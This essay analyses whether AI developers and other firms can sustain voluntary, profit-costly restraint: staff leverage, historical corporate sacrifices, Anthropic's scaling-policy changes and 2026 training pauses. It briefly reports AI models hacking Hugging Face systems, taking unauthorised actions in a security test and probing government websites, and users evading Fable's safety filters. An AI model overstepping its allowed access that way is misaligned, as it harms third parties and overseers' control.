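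The law firm WilmerHale reached a different conclusion after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because it was concerned about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion and had not expected the firing to destabilise the company.

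A committee of the reconstituted board commissioned that review, and OpenAI published only a summary. Toner and McCauley did not dispute that trust had broken down. Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) quotes a joint statement in which they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The two accounts are partly compatible, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot supervise safety. But the directors were not trying to delay a particular model, so the crisis does not show how staff would have reacted to a delay.

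The episode does show that staff can defeat a board that has the law on its side. Gadinis, writing in Fortune in May 2026, gives more of the credit to money, arguing that the charter and the capital were in conflict and "the capital won." The order of events suggests that this is only half right. The directors resisted Microsoft and Thrive all weekend and gave in only after nearly every employee had threatened to leave. But Microsoft's money made that threat believable, because few other companies could have hired 770 people at once and given them the computers they needed.

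The employees' motives are harder to establish. The share sale gave many of them a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but anyone who moved to Microsoft would probably have lost the chance to sell at that price. They may also have been loyal to Altman, or afraid that the company would collapse. Signing was fairly low-risk because they wrote only that they might resign, and the risk fell as more people signed.

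### Anthropic's staff after the listing

Anthropic's employees now have far more money at stake. NPR puts the combined equity of its 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each. That estimate may include the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion. If so, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million, and recent recruits probably have much less. An employee with $17 million of shares would lose $1.7 million if the share price fell 10%, but about $30,000 from a single delay that cost the company $3 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion.

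Roberto Tallarita told NPR that Anthropic's founders and employees might ally against its trust in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for a couple of months of extra testing. According to NPR, any one founder could block the trust's dissolution, because all seven must agree to it. But OpenAI's staff prevailed over their board without a vote, by threatening to quit. Anthropic's trustees can appoint directors who own no shares, but those directors would still need engineers to stay.

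The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity weaken their personal financial incentive to protect the share price. If the price falls by 10%, a founder with $20 billion of shares loses $2 billion on paper, but she planned to keep only $400 million of that. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the pledge would work like an 80% tax, making her care less about payouts and freer to sacrifice profit. This assumes she is indifferent to the other $1.6 billion. If she thinks her donations will save many lives, she may be just as reluctant to lose that money.

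Wealth can also make staff more independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Someone who sold $1.7 million of shares can afford to resign on principle, though most of her fortune would still be in the company. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told NPR that so much new wealth will "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

### When staff push for caution

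Employees who are hard to replace have also used that leverage to demand restraint, most famously at Google, where they protested against a military AI contract called Project Maven. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes a brief in which some former OpenAI employees urged a federal court to take seriously the constraints of the company's original nonprofit form.

Staff who want caution have a practical advantage. A developer needs its engineers to finish and release a model, so a team can hold it up directly by refusing to do the work, though this will fail if the company can give the job to someone else. Employees who oppose a delay have to threaten to leave, because a delay requires much less work that they could refuse to do.

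Employees are more likely to push for caution when the danger is obvious, they have little to lose and the company cannot easily replace them. They are more likely to push against it when they are about to sell shares or think the company's survival is at risk. At OpenAI, 97% of staff signed the letter in 2023, while by an early count 3.3% had signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development. The comparison is rough because the statement was not about an emergency at their own company, but it suggests that staff unite much more easily against a threat to their employer than against a danger to the public.

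Where employees can go also matters. If an engineer quits because her company is too slow, a faster rival gains her skills. During the 2023 crisis, Kreps suggested that removing Altman might simply move development out of OpenAI rather than slow it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). An engineer who quits because her company is reckless may strengthen a more careful one, but her old company's staff will be less cautious on average. Fried and Reiter note that the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left OpenAI to start companies that could compete with it.

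## Companies outside AI that gave up profit voluntarily

Companies in older industries have also given up sales for other people's sake, and enough time has passed to see how some of those decisions turned out. The table groups six well-known cases by the limit that mattered in the end.

| Limit that mattered | Company | Money at stake | Who could have stopped it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
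| A lawsuit | None of the six | – | – | – |
| Rivals | None directly | – | – | – |
| Investors or lenders | Malden Mills (1995) | Idle workers' wages and a $100 million gap in rebuilding costs | Lenders | Bankrupt after six years; owner lost control |
| | Danone (2020) | Unknown | Directors and shareholders | Chief executive removed after nine months |
| | BP (2020) | Profit on 1.1 million barrels a day by 2030 | Shareholders | Weakened in 2023, abandoned in 2025 |
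| None | Google (2010) | About $300 million of revenue a year | Its founders and chief executive | Planned a return, then cancelled it by 2019 |
| | CVS (2014) | $2 billion of revenue a year | Shareholders | No reported reversal |
| | Dick's Sporting Goods (2018) | $150–300 million of sales in the first year | Customers | Extended to more stores in 2019 |

### Giving up a sideline

In January 2010, after an attack on its computer systems, Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search service, even if that meant closing its offices in the country. Economic Observer's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* (2010) reprints the statement. In March the company began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google (2010) said China's government had made clear that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement".

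Google got roughly 1.4% of its revenue from China, or about $300 million of more than $22 billion, according to a New York Times article, *For Google, a Threat to China With Little Revenue at Stake* (2010). Google's shares fell by nearly 3% the day after the January announcement and soon regained most of the loss. Investors who objected could not have outvoted the company's leaders, because its two founders and its chief executive held about 68% of the votes, according to Google's *Form 10-K* (2010).

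The American pharmacy chain CVS announced in February 2014 that it would stop selling tobacco by October. Chain Store Age's *No butts about it* reports that the company expected to lose about $2 billion of revenue a year, which would reduce profit by 17 cents per share. PBS cites a calculation that the lost revenue was only 1.6% of the company's total.

Dick's Sporting Goods gave up a similar proportion after the Parkland shooting, when it stopped selling assault-style rifles and refused to sell any gun to customers under 21. The company put its lost sales at about $150 million, or 1.7% of annual revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Restricting Gun Sales Cost Dick's $150 Million Last Year* (2019). Later reports gave higher figures of about $250 million (OutdoorHub's *Dick’s Sporting Goods Reports New Gun Policies Cost the Company Major Coin*, 2019) and $300 million (Fortune, 2019). The Philadelphia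 Inquirer (2019) reported that Dick's also destroyed about $5 million worth of rifles that it could have returned to the manufacturers, and that by October 2019 it had removed guns and ammunition from 125 stores.

Google, CVS and Dick's all kept their main businesses. An AI developer that holds back its best model withholds the product its customers most want. The hypothetical three-month delay would cost $5 billion in sales, about 7% of a year's revenue for a company of Anthropic's size. That is more than four times the share CVS gave up, although CVS loses its tobacco revenue every year and the delay would happen once.

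### Whether the survivors made a real sacrifice

CVS probably recovered much of the profit it gave up by dropping tobacco. It left its 2014 profit forecast and five-year projections unchanged, and said it had found other opportunities to offset the loss. It was also trying to win business from doctors and health plans, and its chief medical officer thought the decision would give it a "competitive advantage" with doctors. Pitt Pharmacy, where CVS's chief executive had studied, traces the decision to industry changes under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance reform law.

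The share price gives a rough idea of how much of the lost profit investors expected CVS to make up. If they had expected to lose 17 cents a share every year and required a 10% return, each share should have fallen by about $1.70. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that the shares slipped by 55 cents, to $65.56, soon after the announcement, which suggests that investors expected the company to make up about two-thirds of the loss. This estimate is not very reliable, because the 55-cent drop came before the market opened, when few people trade.

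How much profit Dick's gave up depends on what customers would otherwise have bought. Guns have much slimmer margins than the retailer's other goods, so $300 million of lost gun sales would have cost it relatively little profit. But hunters also bought boots, hats and jackets, so losing them as customers cost more. Dick's shares dropped sharply two weeks after the announcement, which *Dick's Sporting Goods Is Tumbling* (Davies, 2018) attributed to poor sales of everything else. Sales later grew at its gun-free stores, so Dick's may have lost nothing in the end.

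Google had commercial reasons to leave China as well. It was far behind its local competitor Baidu, and critics suggested that the attack gave it an excuse to cut its losses. Many of the regulators and privacy campaigners who had criticised Google over the previous year now praised it. Siva Vaidhyanathan of the University of Virginia pointed out that Google would have suffered terrible damage if an activist had gone to jail because someone had broken into his Gmail account.

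China was still a valuable market to give up. Enders Analysis' *Google.cn shutdown could cost $2-4bn to 2015* (2010) estimated that Google would lose revenue equal to 8.5% to 17% of its 2009 total, spread over about six years. In 2018 the public learned of Project Dragonfly, Google's secret plan for a search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship. The plan suggests that Google's managers also thought the market was valuable.

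Nobody outside Google forced it to reconsider its 2010 exit from China. Its founders had been free to leave, and the company was also free to plan a return, Project Dragonfly, once its leaders' priorities had changed. Employees, lawmakers and the public then objected (TechNode, 2019). ITPro's *Google’s secret Project Dragonfly finally 'terminated'* reports that many employees saw the project as a betrayal of Google's 2010 promise. In July 2019 a Google vice-president told a Senate committee that the company had terminated it. The protests probably helped to preserve Google's restraint, although the company did not publicly give them as the reason.

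These sacrifices may have done less good than the headlines suggested. Drugstores accounted for less than 4% of American retail cigarette sales, and smokers could easily buy cigarettes somewhere other than CVS. Many of Dick's former customers went to Cabela's, Bass Pro and local gun dealers. Chinese users still had Baidu, which complied with the censors.

Other companies sometimes copied the example, as Walmart and Kroger did when they tightened their gun rules after Dick's. But David Yoffie of Harvard Business School doubted that companies would gain much by following Google out of China, because the first one "gets all the headlines" and the second looks like a follower. If he is right, publicity may make up for the profit that one company gives up, but not for what a whole industry would lose by doing the same.

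### When investors and lenders stepped in

Malden Mills, a textile company in Lawrence, Massachusetts, made Polartec fleece. In December 1995 a fire destroyed most of its buildings. Aaron Feuerstein, whose grandfather had founded the company, kept nearly 3,000 employees on the payroll and paid for their health insurance, according to the Portland Press Herald. He also gave them Christmas bonuses and continued their pay for three months, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Manufacturer trying to save U.S. jobs*. He promised to build a modern factory on the same site, although many other New England mill owners had moved to places with lower wages.

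The company filed for bankruptcy in November 2001. Rebuilding probably cost it much more than paying idle workers did, though people often tell the story as if Feuerstein's kindness to those workers ruined him. The Christian Science Monitor's *At Malden Mills, one good turn deserves another* puts the cost of rebuilding at $400 million, of which insurance covered three-quarters, leaving a gap of $100 million. Three months of pay for 3,000 people would have come to $22.5 million if each worker cost $2,500 a month, which is only a guess. The company had also missed its sales goals for two years, according to The Forward's *Fabled Mill Owner Works To Manufacture a Miracle*.

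Feuerstein had to answer to lenders, though not to a stock market. Leatherbiz's *Feuerstein asked to step down by Malden Mills creditors* (2002) reports that the creditors' group asked him to step down in June 2002. He had until August 2003 to raise $92 million or lose control of the company. His successor, a former Tommy Hilfiger executive, had to satisfy the lenders, according to The Seattle Times' *New CEO at Malden Mills follows a legend* (2004). The workers had received their wages years earlier, and Feuerstein later said that he would do it all again. The creditors could punish him for his generosity, but they could not take the wages back. An AI developer that finishes a three-month delay before its next funding round is in a similar position.

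Shareholders of the French food company Danone removed the legal obstacle to restraint in advance. In June 2020, about 99% of them voted to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a legal form that gives a French company more scope to consider social and environmental aims. The investment firm Artisan Partners, which soon campaigned against the chief executive, did not support the change, according to Econlib.

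Danone's bottled water sales fell badly during the pandemic while other large food companies thrived. Two shareholders, Artisan with 3% of the company and Bluebell Capital with far less, called for Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, to go. According to a case study from the business school INSEAD, the board announced that it unanimously supported Faber and that he would remain chief executive until it found a successor. Two weeks later, in March 2021, a divided board removed him from both posts.

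The two funds could not have outvoted Danone's other shareholders, but they benefited from disagreements among the directors. Bluebell's co-founder told Reuters, in an interview carried by ESM Magazine, that he had noticed these disagreements the previous summer. Faber could still lose his job despite his new legal freedom to pursue wider aims.

It is less clear that he lost his job because of those aims. The funds complained mainly about poor operations and bad investments, though Bluebell also said that Danone had not struck the right balance between shareholder value and sustainability, as The Conversation's *Danone’s CEO has been ousted for being progressive* reports. Shareholders might have turned against a chief executive with the same results and no social mission. There is also no good estimate of how much profit Danone had given up, so Faber's removal is weak evidence of how large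 a sacrifice its investors would have tolerated.

BP made a more measurable promise in August 2020, when the British oil company said it would cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030, from 2.6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. It also planned to raise its yearly low-carbon investment tenfold, to around $5 billion. BP's *Form 6-K* (2020) presents the strategy as good for both shareholders and society, with growing profits and large share buybacks.

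BP planned to achieve part of the 40% reduction by selling oil and gas fields. The buyer of a field can keep producing from it, and the seller receives money for the profits it gives up. BP may therefore have sacrificed less, and helped the climate less, than the 40% figure implied.

BP began to retreat in February 2023, when it reduced its planned cut in output to 25%. It had just reported a record yearly profit of $28 billion, according to The Irish Times' *BP reports record $28bn profit, rows back on cutting oil output* (2023). High oil prices had made restraint more expensive. The new target allowed about 500,000 more barrels a day in 2030 than the old one, and each extra $10 of profit per barrel would add $1.8 billion a year to the profit from those barrels.

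BP's shares lagged behind those of its main rivals, and the activist fund Elliott eventually bought about 5% of the company. In February 2025 BP dropped every target it had set in August 2020. BP's *Growing shareholder value* (2025) announces an increase in oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year and a production target of 2.3–2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. The Irish Times' *BP to slash renewables spending in pivot back to oil and gas* (2025) describes the change as partly an attempt to fend off Elliott.

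Elliott was probably not the only cause, because BP's first retreat came two years before the fund's investment became known. *'Too far, too fast'* (Blum, 2025) also lists problems unrelated to climate policy, including $24 billion of write-offs in Russia and continuing payments for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP's output fell 17% between the end of 2019 and early 2025, while demand for oil and gas was rising. Its chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, told shareholders that the company had been too optimistic about how quickly the world would stop using fossil fuels (BP, 2025).

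If BP's leaders believed their forecasts in 2020, they made a bad bet rather than choosing to give up profit. An American court would normally protect such a bet, but investors can wait to see whether it pays off, and BP's board had given them figures to judge it by. An AI company that defends delaying a model as good business faces the same risk, because investors may decide the delay was a mistake if rivals release similar models and nothing goes wrong.

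BP has not returned to the 2020 plan. Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026) reports that BP expected a charge of $3–4.5 billion on its transition businesses, such as renewable energy and electric-vehicle charging. Auchincloss's successor, Meg O'Neill, promised to update the strategy in December 2026.

### What rivals and courts did

No competitor directly forced any of the six companies to change course, but competition influenced the three that investors or lenders stopped. Danone's critics could point to food companies that were doing better, and BP's could point to Exxon Mobil, which was worth nearly six times as much by July 2025. Malden Mills was paying Massachusetts wages in an industry that had largely moved away. In each case, the investors or lenders acted when the company was doing badly, so they may have been reacting more to weak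 sales and low profits than to its generosity.

Company and press accounts of the six cases mention no ruling in which a court applied directors' duty to shareholders. The Washington Times (2018) reports a lawsuit over the new gun rules, but a 20-year-old customer brought it, alleging age discrimination. A bankruptcy court oversaw the dispute at Malden Mills, but that dispute concerned creditors. Reporters could have missed a shareholder suit that ended quickly.

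That count of zero in six is weaker evidence against the legal explanation than it seems, because only Google, CVS and Dick's were American companies with public shareholders who might have sued under the rules that bind most AI developers. Danone is French, BP is British, and Feuerstein's family had long run Malden Mills as its own business. Even if courts blocked half of all such decisions, there would be a one-in-eight chance that they blocked none of the decisions at three randomly chosen companies.

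Leaders at Google and Dick's came close to making the kind of admission that hurt Ford in *Dodge v. Ford*. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, said the company would not stay in an intolerable market for financial reasons. Edward Stack of Dick's was just as dismissive of what his policy cost. Neither statement appears to have led to a ruling against directors. But each company could have offered a court a plausible business reason, and the amounts were too small to make a lawsuit very attractive, so a board that openly gave up a fifth of its profit might fare worse.

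### The companies that never tried

The six cases are famous because something memorable happened, such as a chief executive losing his job or a mill owner becoming a folk hero. A company that spends 1% of its revenue protecting strangers would rarely make the news, so these cases don't show that investors or lenders end half of all voluntary sacrifices.

A company that abandons the idea before announcing it leaves even less evidence. Suppose 100 boards consider a large sacrifice. Lawyers persuade 60 that it would be illegal, fear of competitors deters another 30, and the remaining ten go ahead. Investors later stop five of those. Someone who studied only the ten public cases would conclude that investors were the main obstacle and the law was irrelevant, although legal advice had stopped 60 companies. If lawyers had instead deterred 30 boards and competitors 60, the ten public cases would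 look the same.

Historical cases therefore exaggerate the importance of limits that take effect after a company has acted, such as investors selling, lenders foreclosing or activists campaigning. These reactions are often public. Earlier limits are harder to see, because lawyers usually give their advice in private and managers can work out for themselves that a rival would take their customers.

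The people in these stories were also unusually willing to give up money. Stack destroyed rifles he could have returned, and Feuerstein, already in his seventies, insisted on rebuilding in Lawrence. Their experiences help show what can stop a determined leader, but they show much less about companies whose leaders never wanted to make a sacrifice, whatever the law or the market would have allowed.

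## AI companies that held back voluntarily

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write convincing news stories, but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce lies and spam. It published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. Later in August two researchers from Brown University released their own replica of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no products to sell in 2019, so it lost little revenue by waiting.

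In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies restricted their facial recognition software. Amazon barred American police from using its software for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to police departments until a federal law regulated the technology. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition. In 2023, however, it won a British government contract for a biometric system that included face matching, which IBM said was not general-purpose. Police work was a tiny part of each company's sales, and smaller suppliers such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police.

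In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Other contractors took over the Maven work. In February 2025, Google dropped the weapons pledge, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Google had given up little business when it made the pledge, but by 2025 armed forces wanted far more AI.

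The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind as companies that once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans from 2024 onward. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said of the old bans, "Boy oh boy has that changed," in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

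Anthropic made a much more demanding promise in September 2023, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. For example, if Anthropic had expected its next model to help amateurs make biological weapons and its defences against theft were not ready, it would have had to pause regardless of what OpenAI was doing.

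Anthropic's original commitment to pause training was worded more loosely than many people remember. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June 2026, quotes the company's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safeguards fall behind. Anthropic also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the later changes, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic stresses this right but concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself to the mast, as Ulysses did to resist the sirens. One longtime critic says Anthropic employees described the policy to him that way more than a dozen times.

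Anthropic loosened the policy in October 2024 by replacing some numerical rules with general ones and testing its models less often. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and to 1.7 a year later.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in two situations:

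- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic has not promised to wait if a careless competitor is close behind. Its two remaining promises cover situations where a company loses relatively little by waiting. In the two-developer game, a company with a large lead could profitably delay, and one whose customers paid a modest premium for caution did best by copying its rival.

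In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Later revisions let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. But directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority of the board until 14 April, seven weeks after Anthropic dropped the commitment.

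### Whether rivals, investors or the law changed the policy

Anthropic justified dropping unilateral commitments by pointing to its rivals. It argued in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Quartz, the company also cited a regulatory climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution.

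The policy's explanation of the change mentions neither a duty to shareholders nor pressure from investors. Anthropic also admits that the dangerous situation the policy describes "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, because it expected competition to make a pause harmful.

A company is unlikely to disclose that its investors asked for a weaker safety policy, so Anthropic's silence about investors is little evidence that they had no influence. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that they mattered a great deal. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month as the policy change, at a valuation that made sense only if revenue reached hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Each weakening of the policy also came at a higher valuation than the last. But Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $380 billion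 between the first and third versions of the policy, so a revision at almost any date would have come at a higher valuation. A request from an investor would be better evidence, but none has come to light. Investor pressure also overlaps with competition as an explanation, since investors would dislike a pause largely because rivals could take Anthropic's customers.

GovAI, a research organisation, accepted much of Anthropic's reasoning. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI found Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and that GovAI preferred an honest limit to a promise the company would not keep. GovAI also warned that other developers had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken them too.

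### What the critics say

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf says that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its chatbot can do today.

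On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it had organised with a broad group of critics. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says the company uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The signers disagree about much else. They include people who want to pause AI development and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster development under the name "Beff Jezos" and whom Constantin (2026) singles out in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Oliver Hart, who introduced the term "amoral drift" with Luigi Zingales, also signed.

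The statement's signers, some of whom run AI companies, say that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". This is only partly fair, because the company published each new version with a list of changes. But the signers also raise a possibility that Anthropic's explanation leaves out, which is that its leaders may want to be first. If so, that ambition would limit the company's restraint even if competition eased. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar charge when he resigned from Anthropic in September. In Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, he says both companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

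The February change would make sense whether Anthropic's leaders feared careless rivals or simply wanted to win.

### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and negotiations collapsed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

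Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge, Rita Lin, suspended the designation and the orders behind it, ruling that they were probably retaliation for protected speech. A parallel designation stayed in force. The district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. In September, as Nolan reports, a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

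Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, about 0.3% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. The potential loss was much larger, because businesses that work with the government might also drop a supplier that the Pentagon had called a risk. Anthropic told the court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk. In its October prospectus, it still warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

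Anthropic kept growing despite the damage, and its valuation more than doubled between February and late May. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that the fight helped, because business customers want AI they can trust and a court case made Anthropic's principles visible. That may be true, but the company was also selling popular new models, and nobody knows how much it would have grown without the dispute. The safest conclusion is that a fast-growing developer can withstand a dispute with even a very powerful customer if most of its sales are elsewhere.

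### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April, while still in a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public and offered it only to invited organisations under Project Glasswing. By June, about 200 vetted organisations in more than 15 countries had access.

On 9 June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most capable class that anyone could use. Fable has filters that detect risky requests about biology and cybersecurity and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic had kept this class off general sale for about two months before selling a version with more safeguards.

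The founders' letter in the prospectus gives no figure for the revenue lost by waiting, but a very rough upper limit is about $4 billion. Anthropic was expecting $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter and earned $17.0 billion in the third. The estimate assumes that the whole increase came from Fable and that an earlier release would have brought it forward by two months. The true figure is probably much lower, because the older models were also winning customers and the invited organisations were potential customers too. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter despite the restriction.

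This is the closest real case to the hypothetical three-month delay. Anthropic had a finished model that customers wanted, but for a time sold it to almost nobody. However, the delay lasted only two months, and the company gained publicity and close relationships with large organisations while it waited.

### Pausing research

Developers began pausing training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an internal test. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the pause in August. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included one of its models taking unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

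Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies used their pauses to add monitoring that can stop a model automatically. The pauses followed the July statement in which many of their employees asked for help in slowing development, and some people in the industry credited the statement with prompting them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify instead of "ad hoc decisions".

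In September OpenAI paused again, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that he expected voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace" until developers agreed on shared standards (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

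All of these pauses followed accidents, but Anthropic says no incident prompted its next one. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted better defences against theft and better alignment (making the model's behaviour match human intentions). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one.

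Some reports made the delay sound bigger than it was. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage from Amodei's essay that refers only to pretraining, so Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. One reader replied that the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a trick.

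A six-week delay is long when American AI developers are seldom more than a few months apart. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was improving some of its models' abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, work that once took six months would take three, so Anthropic would finish sooner than before even with the delay.

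### How investors reacted to the November delay

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced its first safety delay as a listed company. The rise added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, nearly 90 times the cost of the hypothetical $3 billion delay. People who stress investors' impatience might have expected the shares to fall.

One day's trading cannot show that investors liked the delay. The shares had been listed for less than two weeks, too short a time to establish how they normally move with the market. They were already swinging widely, having fallen below their $83 issue price the week before (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). There were also rumours that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of how powerful its models were. In his essay, Amodei called for laws that would slow competitors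 as well.

The reaction still counts against one prediction in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, which argued that markets reward visible refusals, such as the one to the Pentagon, but cannot reward restraint in training because outsiders cannot see it. The paper also named three findings that would prove it wrong about Anthropic's ability to stop itself. The strongest was a disclosed delay of something important after the company had listed its shares, and Anthropic disclosed such a delay within two weeks of listing. But its managers chose the delay and can end it, so the episode does not show that anyone could make them wait longer.

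### Which kinds of restraint lasted

| Restraint | Duration | Known cost | What ended or sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | Nine months | Little | Others had copied the model, and OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
| Google's weapons pledge | Over six years | Small at first | Google cited global competition |
| Amazon's ban on police use of facial recognition | Extended indefinitely in 2021 | Small | Amazon chose to extend it |
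| Anthropic's promise to pause whatever rivals do | 29 months | None on record | Anthropic cited competitors |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Still in force in October 2026 | $200 million contract, plus lost federal business | Other customers and partial success in court |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Two months until a similar class of model went on general sale | Unknown | New safeguards |
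| OpenAI's first training pause | Two weeks | Unknown | New monitoring |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Unknown | Due to end in January |

Companies kept most of the commitments that were cheap at first, but Google abandoned its weapons pledge once military work became more attractive, much as BP cut back its climate plan when oil prices rose. Anthropic has kept its limits on military use even though the government made them unexpectedly expensive.

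Refusing a customer is less risky for a developer than slowing its research. A developer that turns down a contract loses that revenue, but it can still build the best model and sell it to everyone else. If it loses six weeks of training, it may also start its next model six weeks late, and its losses keep growing if customers move to a rival in the meantime. An open-ended promise to pause is riskier still, because nobody can say in advance how long the safeguards will take. Anthropic made such a promise and gave it up without ever having had to pause.

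The short delays are harder to judge. They ended or will end because the companies decided they had done enough, and outsiders cannot tell whether they would have waited longer without rivals close behind. No developer in the table withheld its best model from every customer for three months while a close competitor sold an equivalent one.

### Pressure from government

Government punishment was one of the strongest pressures Anthropic faced in 2026, and the debate over law and markets leaves it out. A government can punish a company for holding back even when the company's directors, customers and investors accept the decision. The Pentagon was a customer and could have bought from someone else. Instead, it applied a label that could scare away Anthropic's other customers, and the president extended the ban to every federal agency.

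Government can also force a company to hold back. On 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. The government acted on a report that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The chief executive of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had taken the report to the White House. This forced suspension affected far more users than any of the companies' voluntary delays.

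In February the Trump administration punished Anthropic for refusing to allow some uses of its models, and in June it stopped the company from selling two of them. In September Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", a day or so before news of OpenAI's second pause. A developer deciding whether to wait has to guess how officials will react, and their views may change faster than its training schedule.

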